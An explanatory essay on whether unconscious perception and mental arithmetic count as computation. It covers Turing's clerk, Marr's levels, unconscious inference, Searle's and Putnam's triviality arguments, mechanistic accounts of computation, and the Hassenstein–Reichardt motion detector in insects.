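# Does unconscious computation count as computation? Conscious reasoning, perception and mental arithmetic

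## Computation, awareness and the argument from introspection

Unconscious computation is computation in a person who cannot notice or report its steps. Much of cognitive science assumes that it is common. According to the computational theory of mind, seeing, reasoning and understanding speech are computations, or at least include them, and most of these happen without any experience of calculating. Some critics doubt that the brain performs such computations, and others doubt that the word "computation" still means much when nobody is aware of computing.

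Two ordinary experiences illustrate the dispute. A woman looks up from her desk and sees a cup about half a metre away. The distance is part of what she sees. Someone then asks her what 8 × 5 is, and she answers "forty". She may remember learning her tables at school, but she cannot describe any steps that led to the answer. She notices no calculation in either case, and she may well conclude that she made none.

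### The argument from introspection

Her reasoning has three steps:

1. She notices no calculation when she sees the cup or gives the answer.
2. If she were calculating, she would notice it.
3. So she is not calculating.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to deny here, though it would be false for 47 × 86, where most people notice themselves carrying digits. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which is the one that evidence about particular cases can test.

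Someone might believe the second premise because they think calculating is by definition something a person does knowingly, as promising is. Or they might think the definition leaves this open, but that people happen to have good access to their own mental processes.

The factual version looks weak. The online essay *Intuition* points out that when people read a familiar multiplication, picture a hammer or catch a ball, they are aware of the result but not of the steps. A reader's comment below the essay gives a reason to expect this. A calculator can do arithmetic, but making it also produce an explanation of how it got each answer would take a lot of extra work. Getting a result and reporting how one got it are separate abilities, but the second premise assumes that anything with the first also has the second.

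However, the essay is too quick to assume that a brain must do something close to Newtonian physics to catch a ball. Catching the ball does not show which procedure the person used, or whether they used one at all. If the second premise is false, the lack of a felt calculation is not evidence for or against a calculation.

### One function, two algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 6 and 3 with 9, but doesn't specify how to get from the numbers to their sum. An algorithm is a method for getting from the inputs to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines it roughly as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem, with routine instructions that require no ingenuity.

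A child can work out 6 + 3 by counting on from six ("seven, eight, nine"), or by finding the row for 6 and the column for 3 in a printed addition table and reading off the 9. Within the table's range, these two algorithms compute the same function, but they differ in almost every other way. Counting on takes longer as the second number grows, while looking up takes about as long for 9 + 8 as for 2 + 1. Counting on works for any whole numbers, given enough time, but the table gives no answer for pairs outside its range. A slip in counting tends to make the answer wrong by one, whereas a misprint in the table makes one sum wrong and leaves its neighbours right.

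So an observer with a stopwatch and a list of the child's mistakes could make a good guess at the method, even if the child refused to talk about it. (Psychologists have tried this with adults and very small sums, and still disagree about the result.)

The same distinction complicates the woman's answer of "forty". She may have recalled it directly from memory, a process psychologists call retrieval, which is like looking up a table. Or she may have halved eighty or added up eights. If she says she didn't calculate but just knew, she is probably right that she didn't add eights. But retrieval is also a procedure, with an input, a search and an output. Whether it counts as "calculating" depends partly on how broadly one uses the word, and in the broad sense her denial rules out very little.

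### Turing's human computer

The remaining defence of the second premise is that calculating is conscious by definition. The history of the concept gives this some support. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated, and Turing (1936) took such a person as his model in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The Entscheidungsproblem is the problem of finding a general method for deciding whether any given logical formula is provable. To show that there is no such method, Turing needed an exact account of what a method is, and he got it by thinking about a clerk doing sums.

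The clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing replaces the paper with a tape one square wide, which would serve as well. The number of symbols has to be finite, because among infinitely many symbols some would differ too little to tell apart. The clerk's "states of mind" are finite in number for the same sort of reason. The clerk can also take in only so much at a glance. Nobody can tell immediately, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Any complicated operation breaks up into simple ones, in which the clerk changes one symbol or looks at another square nearby, and perhaps passes into another state of mind. The symbols in view and the present state of mind determine what he does next.

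A machine can do the clerk's work if it has one internal configuration for each of his states of mind and a table that fixes the next move for each configuration and symbol. Turing writes that the machine is "directly aware" of the symbol it is scanning, but he puts the phrase in quotation marks and qualifies it with "so to speak".

A second version of the argument replaces the clerk's state of mind with a written note. The clerk can stop at any time and forget the job, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a clerk who does only one step at each sitting and then writes the next note. The tape and the note then contain everything that the rest of the calculation depends on. Whatever else awareness did for the original clerk, its role in the calculation was to keep his place, which the note now does.

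The definition of computing mentions only symbols, states and the transitions between them. Awareness can seem part of the idea because the definition was modelled on a person who knew what he was doing. A defender of the second premise can still insist on an everyday sense of "calculate" in which calculating has to be conscious. The woman did not calculate in that sense, and cognitive scientists never claimed that she did.

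Edge's *The Rational Unconscious* credits Turing with seeing first that an unconscious machine could go through the same steps as conscious human computers, and then that much of the human mind could itself be an unconscious computer. This history is a bit loose. The essay's human computers are the women who decoded German ciphers at Bletchley Park, but Turing's paper dates from before the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits the first proposal of a Turing-like model of the mind to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. More importantly, the second step is much larger than the first. A machine that computes without awareness shows that computing does not require awareness, but it does not show that brains compute.

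According to the encyclopedia, those who think that brains compute mean that the mind is literally a computing system. They need not hold that it is programmable like a laptop (most Turing machines are not programmable) or that it carries out one instruction at a time.

### Marr's three levels

If a brain can compute without its owner noticing, we need a way other than introspection to describe what it computes and how. The most widely used scheme comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) introduces it using the example of a supermarket cash register.

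The top level describes what the register does, which is add, and explains why. Marr derives addition from rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together these rules define addition, so it would be wrong for a register to multiply the prices.

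The middle level is the procedure and the notation it works on. A register typically uses ordinary numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a column goes over nine. The notation matters because adding in columns works much better with Arabic numerals (37) or binary (100101) than with Roman numerals (XXXVII). The bottom level is the material, which might be wires and transistors or, in an older register, gears.

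Marr remarks that a child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the cash register. Only the child can explain what carrying is, but this difference does not affect any of Marr's three levels of description. One could give a full account of an adding device, in his sense, without raising the question of awareness.

The levels are only loosely connected, so an answer at one level is compatible with several at the next. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, worked on stereo vision, in which the visual system gets depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. They published one algorithm for matching the images in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on what people see under controlled conditions counted against the first as an account of the brain and in favour of something like the second, but the theory of what the system has to compute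 stayed the same. Nobody could have chosen between the two algorithms by attending to what depth looks like. Marr explained that experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms go wrong in different ways when they reach their limits or lack information they need. The same explanation applies to the child with the table.

### Unconscious inference, from Ibn al-Haytham to Helmholtz

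The idea that seeing involves unconscious reasoning is much older than the theory of computation. The mathematician Ibn al-Haytham, born around 965, wrote the *Optics* in Cairo, most probably between 1028 and 1038 (El-Bizri, 2018, *Arabic classical traditions in the history of the exact sciences*). In his theory, pure sensation supplies only light and colour. To see shape, size, distance and other properties, the viewer also needs recognition, discernment or *qiyās*, a kind of inference by comparison. The *Secundus tractatus*, the Latin version of the second book, gives the example of myrtle green and pistachio green. A viewer sees that both are green and that one is more vivid. The difference between them is not itself a green that could reach the eye, so the viewer has to compare them to see it.

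A viewer would judge the distance of a cup in a similar way. Silva's *Perceptual Judgement in Late Medieval Perspectivist Psychology* reconstructs the steps: something outside the viewer is affecting the eye; a thing that does this cannot be lying directly on the eye; so there is some distance between them. To work out how much distance, the viewer must also see a continuous series of objects and know the size of at least one of them.

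According to Ibn al-Haytham, nobody notices these inferences because they are very fast and their premises are very familiar. People notice themselves inferring only when it is difficult. Finding out *how* one perceived something also takes a second, much slower inference, which people do not make while they are busy looking. This bears directly on the second premise of the argument from introspection.

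Ibn al-Haytham's evidence is a child who, when shown two fruits, takes the prettier one. He infers that the child must have compared them, which seems fair. He also claims that the child used a general premise, that the more beautiful is better and the better is worthier of choice, without perceiving that it did so. This is less convincing, because the child could have made the same choice without any premise if pretty fruit simply attracted it. Historians also disagree about what sort of faculty makes the inference. Silva takes it to be sensory, as the historian A. I. Sabra did, while other readers assign it to reason.

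The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz made his phrase "unconscious inference" central to a theory of vision in the 1860s. A textbook inference applies a general rule to a particular case. In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, Helmholtz explained that in perception a new sense impression supplies the case, and the rule need never have been put into words. The rule builds up from a long series of experiences that the person has since forgotten. Helmholtz compares this to a native language, whose words adults understand without effort or reflection, with no idea when or from which examples they learned them. He therefore attributes the lack of awareness to how people learn, whereas Ibn al-Haytham attributes it mainly to speed and habit. By 1878 Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase, to avoid confusion with an idea of Schopenhauer's that had the same name and that Helmholtz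 considered obscure and unjustified.

In the modern version, according to the entry on unconscious inference in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the visual system has to settle on an interpretation within about a tenth to a third of a second, before the person is aware of what she will see. Conscious knowledge does not change the outcome. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled fins at their ends still look unequal to people who know they are equal.

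According to the same entry, very little is known about how these inferences operate. In many cases, then, "inference" describes the task, at Marr's top level, rather than a particular algorithm. Some psychologists reject the word entirely. James Gibson held that the information in a scene is rich enough to specify what is there without inference or internal representation. The entry's objection is that this view has trouble explaining why people see an ambiguous picture first one way and then another while the picture stays the same.

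In all these examples the person is aware of the cup, the fruit or the spoken word, and of the result. The process is unconscious because she is unaware of the steps in between. With an unseen stimulus, she is unaware of the input itself. For example, a digit may appear so briefly, with other patterns just before and after it, that she reports seeing no digit. Findings about unseen stimuli do not carry over to unconscious steps, or the reverse. Even if nobody could add two digits without seeing them, people might still be unaware of all the steps by which they add the digits they do see.

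### Three claims about the cup

"She computes the distance of the cup" can now mean three quite different things.

Saying that a person, or her visual system, computes distance can mean that she or it conforms to a function, so that the distance she sees varies with the images in her eyes as some formula describes. This is a weak claim, because a falling stone also conforms to a law of motion, and few people would say that the stone calculates its path. A theorist who claims only this much is giving an as-if description, which predicts what happens without committing the theorist to any account of what goes on inside.

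It can also mean that something in her runs a particular algorithm, so that inner states and causal steps correspond to the states and steps of the procedure. Philosophers disagree about what this correspondence requires, and on the most permissive accounts even the stone might count as running an algorithm. Supporting the claim requires evidence beyond correct answers, from timing, characteristic errors or the nerve cells.

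Or it can mean that she reasons or follows a rule, so that the content of the rule guides her and she doesn't merely behave as it describes. Turing's clerk follows rules in this sense, but the cash register does not, although it runs an algorithm. If an algorithm runs in the woman's visual system, it is what philosophers call subpersonal, meaning that it belongs to a part of her and not to her as a thinker. She doesn't carry it out herself, just as she doesn't regulate her own blood sugar.

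The argument from introspection is strongest against the third claim. Perhaps nobody can reason or follow a rule without some awareness of doing so, although linguists who study rules that speakers could never state have reason to disagree. Even if that is true, it follows only that the woman herself did not work out how far away the cup was. Her visual system may have done so by an algorithm, and her failure to notice one is not evidence either way.

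## A falling stone and a marble adder: when a physical process runs an algorithm

It is hard to say what a process must do to run an algorithm, beyond conforming to a function. A stone that falls freely for t seconds covers a distance s = ½gt², where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it falls about 44 metres in three seconds. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle, 1997) gives the stone a mock analysis in Marr's three levels. Its task is to reach the ground in a certain time, its algorithm matches distances to times, and its hardware is the rock, the earth and the air between them. Searle argues that if the stone processes information, then everything does.

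The usual reply is that a function describes the stone's fall, but the stone does not compute it because it has no symbols or representations. Searle accepts this distinction but objects that nobody has said what makes something in a brain a symbol, apart from someone treating it as one.

### Cows, calculators and walls

Searle calls a feature observer-relative if it depends on people's attitudes. A piece of paper is a ten-pound note only because people treat it as money, whereas its mass does not depend on anyone's attitudes. He doesn't mean that observer-relative features are arbitrary or unreal, since a rise in interest rates can change the value of a currency.

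Searle thinks that computation, like money, depends on how people treat things. Suppose someone measures a cliff by dropping a stone, timing its fall at three seconds, and using the formula for free fall to get 44 metres. They have used the stone as a simple analog computer, but it would have fallen the same way with nobody there. A farmer can add three and two by counting the cows in two fields, but the cows are not adding. Searle thinks a pocket calculator isn't adding either. Its circuits change state, and its users interpret the changes as arithmetic.

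In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle also says that, on the textbook definition, a thing is a digital computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states in the right way. He argues that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in them matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. By that definition, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

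Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably stop the wall from counting as a computer. He thinks his main objection would survive, because symbols would still need a user, and the brain, unlike a laptop, has none. If we imagine a little reader inside the brain, we then have to explain how that reader sees or adds. Searle likens asking how the visual system computes distance from the size of an image on the retina to asking how a nail computes the distance it will travel into a board.

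Searle makes one exception, for conscious calculation. When he adds two and two, the calculation does not depend on an observer, because he is consciously manipulating the numerals and this explains his answer. The same is true of Turing's clerk. If Searle is right, only conscious calculation exists independently of anyone's interpretation, and "her visual system computes the distance" has no clear meaning.

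### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued for something like the conclusion about the wall in 1988, in more detail. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof before attacking it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He then takes any ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07:

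1. Divide the period into seven one-minute stretches, and call the rock's conditions during them s₁ to s₇. The rock never returns to exactly the same total physical condition, so the seven do not overlap.
2. Let *a* mean "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and let *b* mean "in s₂, s₄ or s₆".
3. The rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the automaton's ABABABA.

The proof doesn't depend on which rock or automaton we choose. If the proof is correct, every ordinary object runs every automaton of this kind, so we learn nothing about a brain by hearing that it runs one.

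The proof relies on a very generous standard for running an algorithm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, philosophers call this standard the simple mapping account. It holds that a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with computational states so that the two sequences match. Most later accounts restrict the pairing in some way.

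### What the marble adder would have done

A wooden toy that adds two binary digits shows what the simple mapping account leaves out. It has a rocker, a small seesaw that starts out leaning left. The user drops one marble for each digit that is a 1 and none for a 0. If the rocker is leaning left when a marble lands, the marble tips it right and falls out of the machine. If the rocker is leaning right, the marble tips it back left and rolls into a tray. At the end, the rocker shows the ones digit (left for 0, right for 1), and the tray shows the twos digit.

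| First digit | Second digit | Marbles dropped | Tray (twos) | Rocker (ones) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | empty: 0 | left: 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | one | empty: 0 | right: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | one | empty: 0 | right: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | two | one marble: 1 | left: 0 | 2, written "10" |

Suppose someone drops two marbles and gets "10". An opponent could go through a record of the molecules in a nearby wall, label some of their arrangements "rocker left", "rocker right" and "marble in tray", and find the same sequence. For this one run, the wall matches the table as well as the toy does. But if the user had dropped only one marble, the toy would have shown "01". The opponent's labels cover only what the wall did, so we can't use them to work out what it would have done in that case.

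Chalmers's main reply is that an object runs an automaton only if it *would* move to the right next state whenever it was in a given state, however it got there. This must hold for every line of the automaton's table, including those that today's run never used. Putnam's rock fails both conditions. A slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have sent it into conditions that the mapping doesn't cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects that Putnam picks the computation first and then divides the rock's history into states to fit it, so whoever constructs the mapping does all the computing. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes a similar point about a list of whole numbers. Anyone can pair the number N with the Nth step of any computation, and the list would then "implement" it.

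In his reply, Chalmers supposes that the rock contains a clock, which steps through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence dependable, and the other dial settings supply states for the unused lines of the table. Chalmers proves that a rock like this does run every automaton of Putnam's kind. He takes this to show how trivial those automata are. They have no inputs, so each one can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

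Adding inputs to the test helps, but the test is still too weak. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while another does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If we fit the simple machine with a dial and a record of all its inputs, we can map its states onto those of the prime-tester, and by every test so far it will count as running the prime-tester's algorithm.

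Chalmers solves this by breaking each state into parts. Each part of the algorithm's state must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the algorithm specifies. A rigged object can still meet these conditions, but only if each part contains a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the record triples at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and no wall contains such a record. Chalmers thinks that even these impossible objects should not count as running the algorithm, but he leaves open what exactly rules them out.

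*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states, or trace, as an automaton's run. Chalmers grants something close to this but denies that a trace is enough. Whether he is right may depend on whether the question is about experience or algorithms. It seems odd that someone's present experience could depend on a connection in the brain that is currently idle, a puzzle Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin. But a claim that a system runs an algorithm is also a claim about its idle connections. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a printed addition table contained addition if it were blank except for the one sum that a child looked up today.

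So Searle's wall does not run WordStar. His stone is harder to dismiss, because nobody made up s = ½gt² to fit a single fall. If the stone had fallen for two seconds instead of three, it would have covered about 20 metres, as the formula predicts. But the stone seems to lack the steps of the calculation. A person who uses the formula for a three-second fall squares 3 to get 9, multiplies by 9.8 to get 88.2, and halves the result. No state of the stone corresponds to the 9 or the 88.2. The adder does have an intermediate state, since the rocker stands at 1 after the first of two marbles.

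An opponent could answer that the stone runs a different procedure, one that continually adds to the speed and adds the speed to the distance. This would not much trouble Chalmers, because he accepts that every physical system implements some simple automaton and denies only that every system implements every automaton. For him the interesting claim is that the brain runs a particular complicated computation that very few objects run.

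### AND or OR?

Even when a device would behave correctly for every input, there may be no single answer to what it computes. For example, an electronic device with two inputs and one output might put out 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If 5 volts stands for 0 and 0 volts for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR.

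Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace an example of this kind to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. They show that the problem is common but not universal. Swapping all the 0s and 1s turns AND into OR, and "exactly one input is 1" into "both inputs are the same". But it leaves NOT unchanged, because a device that reverses its input still does so under the new labels.

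The marble adder can be treated the same way. If a dropped marble now stands for 0 and a missing marble for 1, with the rocker and tray relabelled to match, then 0 and 0 give 1, 0 and 1 give 2, and 1 and 1 give 3. The toy now adds its two digits plus 1. The ambiguity disappears if we use the toy as the middle column of a longer adder, where a third marble may arrive from the column to its right, because swapping every label then still gives ordinary addition of three digits.

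Before assigning 0s and 1s, we also have to choose which physical states to group together. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe a device with three ranges of voltage, low, middle and high. It gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If we count low and middle together as 0, the device computes "exactly one". If we count middle and high together as 1, it computes OR. They also point out that a device that adds can be used to multiply. If we read each number x as 2 to the power x, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules worked this way, with the user adding lengths and reading off a product.

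This partly supports Searle. The physical facts inside a device do not always determine which function it computes, and the people who use it may determine that by how they read it. Relabelling can turn AND into OR, or adding into multiplying, by a fixed translation in each case, but no such translation will turn the marble adder into WordStar. The order of the steps, the time they take and the places where a marble can get stuck are the same under every reading.

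In some cases the two readings may be equivalent. Suppose the 5-volt device opens a safe when two people turn their keys. "It opens if both keys are turned" and "it stays shut if either key is not turned" describe the same fact, first with AND and then with OR. Fresco and colleagues still recommend that if recordings suggest a group of neurons computes one function, neuroscientists check whether the same recordings fit another, then study the neighbouring neurons to find out which function helps to explain what the animal does. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the brain could benefit from the ambiguity by using one circuit for several tasks.

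### Piccinini: what a mechanism is for

To get a single answer, some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir, appeal to what the states represent. On this view, a voltage counts as 1 or 0 because of what it stands for in the system's interactions with the world. But this requires a theory of representation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Physical Computation* (2018) that something can compute without representing anything or processing information. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, in the sense that a heart valve has the function of keeping blood from flowing backwards. Unlike other mechanisms, it has the function of processing things according to a rule that depends only on certain differences between them, such as high versus low or left versus right, and not on the rest of their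 physical make-up. The marble adder's rule would work equally well with water or voltages. A stomach also has parts with functions, but its function is to digest food, which it could not do with voltages.

The stone doesn't meet the first requirement, because its parts are not organised to do anything. The same reason answers an opponent who insists that the stone performs addition as it gains speed. The wall holds up a roof, but moving its molecules through the states of WordStar isn't part of its function.

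This account has the advantage of explaining mistakes. Suppose a marble sticks in the adder and the toy shows "01" for 1 + 1. On a purely causal account, it has correctly computed some other function. Piccinini can say that it has failed at its purpose, which is to add. A stone has no such purpose, so it cannot fall incorrectly. Because the account depends on purposes, it is also harder to apply to a brain than a causal account is. Anyone applying it must show that evolution or learning gave certain neurons the function of processing differences of a fairly abstract kind, and that the neurons' particular chemistry is not essential to the task. Searle denies the second claim, saying that the specific neurophysiology of vision "matters desperately".

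In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose another test, drawn from the physics of information. An observer who knows the physical state should learn no more about the rest of the computation than one who knows only the computational state it stands for. Putnam's rock fails, because someone who knows that it is in s₅, and not merely in *a*, also knows how much of the run is left. The adder passes, because knowing that the rocker leans slightly further to the right than usual gives no information about the sum. It is unclear whether this test will settle the matter. The line between a laptop and a bucket of water is still hard to justify, as Kersten (2026) says in a review of the book, *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*.

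### Explaining without a definition

Cognitive scientists already use computational explanations, although this debate is unresolved. They propose that the brain perceives depth by computing differences between the two retinal images, and locates sounds by computing differences in arrival time at the two ears. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that such explanations can succeed even if nobody ever defines "computer". He compares them with tools borrowed from other fields. Engineers model traffic jams with the equations of fluids, and need not believe that traffic is literally a fluid. Surgical teams have copied the routines of Formula 1 pit crews. Similarly, Richmond argues, computer science gives brain researchers a good language for describing how causes inside an organism lead from its inputs to its behaviour.

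This is a persuasive account of why the explanations are useful, but it doesn't entirely settle the question about the rock. Richmond wants computational models to describe processes that really occur in the brain, so he needs some way to tell when they do. He thinks ordinary neuroscience supplies it. Neuroscientists wouldn't accept a model of memory just because *some* mapping connected it to the brain. The researcher has to say which terms in the model correspond to which features of the neurons, and those features have to play the right causal role in remembering. Chalmers asks for roughly the same thing, but Richmond draws it from the practice of modelling rather than from a definition.

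### Four meanings of "the brain runs an algorithm"

If Richmond is right, we can ask what a particular scientist is claiming instead of asking whether the brain is a computer. People who say that the brain runs an algorithm mean at least four different things, none of which refers to awareness.

Someone who says that the brain runs an algorithm may be giving only an as-if description, meaning that the algorithm would produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. In *Brains as computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette discusses the claim that the brain computes the position of a sound. If this means only that people turn towards sounds and otherwise behave according to where the sounds are, then in his view we might as well say that people perceive the position of sounds. He thinks the word "computation" suggests something more. Searle illustrates the danger of inferring a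 shared mechanism from matching results: his word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

A stronger claim is that the brain goes through states that correspond to the algorithm's intermediate states, in the same order, and takes longer or makes more errors where the algorithm would. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this strong equivalence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of cognitive science, explained why it matters with a conjuring trick, in a passage that Richmond quotes. We can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without understanding how it got there.

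Brette's most serious objection applies to the claim that the brain runs an algorithm in this sense. He requires the steps of an algorithm to be elementary operations, finite in number, and many lawful processes have none. The planets obey laws of motion without performing operations. Similarly, a computer solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane in small numerical steps, but the membrane does not take those steps. So anyone who makes the claim has to identify the brain's elementary operations, which Brette thinks researchers have rarely done. The demand seems fair, although his definition is somewhat strict, since analog computers work with continuous quantities and many theorists count what they do as computation. The objection also does not show that the brain lacks elementary operations.

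**A stored program.** Someone might also mean that the brain stores instructions and executes them, as a laptop does. Brette argues that this is what being a computer means, since a computer is by definition a programmable machine. He then asks who programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind did, but most neuroscientists don't believe in such a mind. Evolution selects among random changes, which is not literally programming. Learning changes the brain, but a cat cannot reprogram itself to play chess. It is also unclear which part of the brain would be the program. The strengths of connections between neurons are an obvious candidate, but a program needs fixed machinery to act on it, and in a living brain the machinery changes too.

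These are good reasons to doubt that the brain stores and executes a program as a laptop does. But they do not count against its running an algorithm in the weaker sense of going through the algorithm's steps. The marble adder adds numbers in this way, even though it has no stored instructions and nobody can reprogram it without physically altering it.

In the last meaning, the brain is an organ whose work a computer could take over. By one rough count, only about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal directly with the world outside it, and most of these are in the retina. People who use the phrase in this way claim that if surgeons removed all the other neurons and connected these by radio to a very fast computer with the right program, the patient could, in principle, get on as well as before. A computer could not replace a spleen in this way, because it cannot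 filter blood.

Doctors can replace a heart with a pump and a kidney with a dialysis machine, but nobody can replace a brain. Those devices take over physical work, whereas the claim about the brain is that nearly all its work is turning signals into other signals, so its material matters only insofar as it affects those signals. This is close to Piccinini's requirement, and it is a substantial claim because it is false of the liver. It is also unproven, since it assumes that the removed neurons do nothing important that a program could not reproduce. The test is whether the patient can find food and avoid danger, which is a separate question from whether they would still enjoy a cup of tea.

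Another objection, which has some merit, is that the word "algorithm" misleadingly suggests that the brain works the way a computer does. Saying that a computer could do the brain's work means only that *some* program would produce the right signals at the right times, and many different programs might do so. Two scientists could agree that a computer might one day replace the woman's visual system and still disagree about every step by which that system gets from two retinal images to the distance of the cup.

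## How a fly sees motion: an algorithm traced to its neurons

Nobody can yet settle that kind of disagreement about human vision. But fruit flies have smaller brains, and researchers have studied how they do a simpler task, detecting which way an image is moving across the eye. They have compared a proposed algorithm for this task with the fly's cells step by step. A fly cannot report what it notices, so the evidence comes from how insects turn, which illusions mislead them and what their neurons do.

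Flies use motion to steer. If a gust turns a fly to the left, the whole scene slides to the right across its eyes. The fly then turns right, with the scene, which brings it back on course. Biologists call this the optomotor response.

A single light receptor cannot detect the direction of motion. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, explain that when a bar passes in front of a fly's eye, the receptor's voltage rises in the same way whether the bar is going left or right. With two neighbouring receptors, A and B, the order of the signals depends on the direction. However, adding the signals would lose that order, because a spot produces both signals whether it passes A or B first.

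According to Borst and colleagues, any circuit that detects the direction of motion needs inputs from at least two places, a difference in timing between them, and a nonlinear way of combining them. "Nonlinear" means that the response to both inputs together differs from the sum of the responses to each alone.

### Delay, multiply, subtract

The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt proposed a detector with these features in 1956. One half of the detector delays A's signal and multiplies it by B's, and the other half does the same with A and B swapped. The detector then subtracts the second product from the first.

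Suppose the delay is 20 milliseconds, and a spot of light also takes 20 milliseconds to move from one receptor to the other. Each receptor's signal is briefly 1 when the spot reaches it and 0 otherwise.

| Stimulus | Delayed A × B | Delayed B × A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot reaches A at 0 ms, B at 20 ms | Both signals arrive at 20 ms: 1 | B's arrives at 40 ms, A's at 0 ms: 0 | +1 |
| Spot reaches B at 0 ms, A at 20 ms | A's arrives at 40 ms, B's at 0 ms: 0 | Both signals arrive at 20 ms: 1 | −1 |
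| Flash on A and B together at 0 ms | A's arrives at 20 ms, B's at 0 ms: 0 | B's arrives at 20 ms, A's at 0 ms: 0 | 0 |

The subtraction also cancels the response to steady light. If both receptors give a constant 1, each product is 1 and the difference is 0, which is the correct output when nothing moves.

With a fixed delay, a spot that took 40 milliseconds would give no output, because the delayed signal from A would arrive 20 milliseconds too early. The full model uses a filter that spreads each signal out over time, so the output falls off gradually on either side of the best timing. Brightness also changes the output, which is another reason the detector is a poor measure of speed. A spot twice as bright moving at the same speed gives signals of 2 and an output of 4.

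### A beetle on a globe

Hassenstein and Reichardt worked out the detector from the behaviour of a beetle, *Chlorophanus*. *Werner Reichardt* (Poggio and Geiger, 2011) describes how the experimenters glued the beetle's back to a rod so that it could not move its body, head or eyes relative to its surroundings. They gave it a lightweight globe made of grass-like ribs to hold. As the beetle walked in place, it turned the globe under its feet and kept coming to Y-shaped forks. The proportion of left and right choices showed which way it was trying to turn while patterns moved around it.

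The mathematics of the detector led to several predictions that would have been hard to guess from watching beetles. Any pattern of light and dark is a sum of regular wavy stripes of various widths, and shifting these stripes relative to one another can completely change how the pattern looks. According to one prediction, the detector's average output depends on how strong each set of stripes is, but not on how the sets line up. Reichardt (1961), in *Autocorrelation, a principle for evaluation of sensory information*, reported that at any given speed, patterns that differed only in this alignment made the beetles turn equally. We would not expect this result if the beetles were picking out an edge and following it.

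Another prediction separates the detector from a procedure that measures speed. One could divide how quickly the brightness changes at a point by how steeply it varies from that point to the next. For a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second, this gives 10 however wide the stripes are. The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector behaves differently. For regular stripes, its average output is proportional to

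x / (1 + x²), where x = 2πfτ,

multiplied by a factor that depends on the width of the stripes but not on how fast they move. Here f is the temporal frequency, the number of stripe pairs (one dark, one light) that pass a point each second, and τ is the time constant of the delaying filter. The expression is largest when x = 1, so the best frequency is 1/(2πτ). If τ is 45 milliseconds, the best frequency is about 3.5 per second for any width of stripe. Wide stripes therefore have to move faster than narrow ones to get the strongest response.

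Urca and Lehmann (2026), in *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*, tested this on an insect about a millimetre long, with some 60 facets in each eye and perhaps 10,000 brain cells. The thrips walked in circles when a striped drum turned around them. With stripe pairs 45 degrees wide, they turned most strongly when the drum moved at about 150 degrees per second. With pairs 60, 90 and 120 degrees wide, they turned most strongly at about 215, 296 and 419 degrees per second. Dividing each speed by the width of a pair gives 3.3 to 3.6 pairs per second in all four cases. Urca and Lehmann had to estimate the model's time constant by fitting the model to the insects' behaviour, so the shape of the fitted curve is weak evidence. But they fitted it at only one width, and the fitting did not force the peaks for the other widths to fall at the same frequency.

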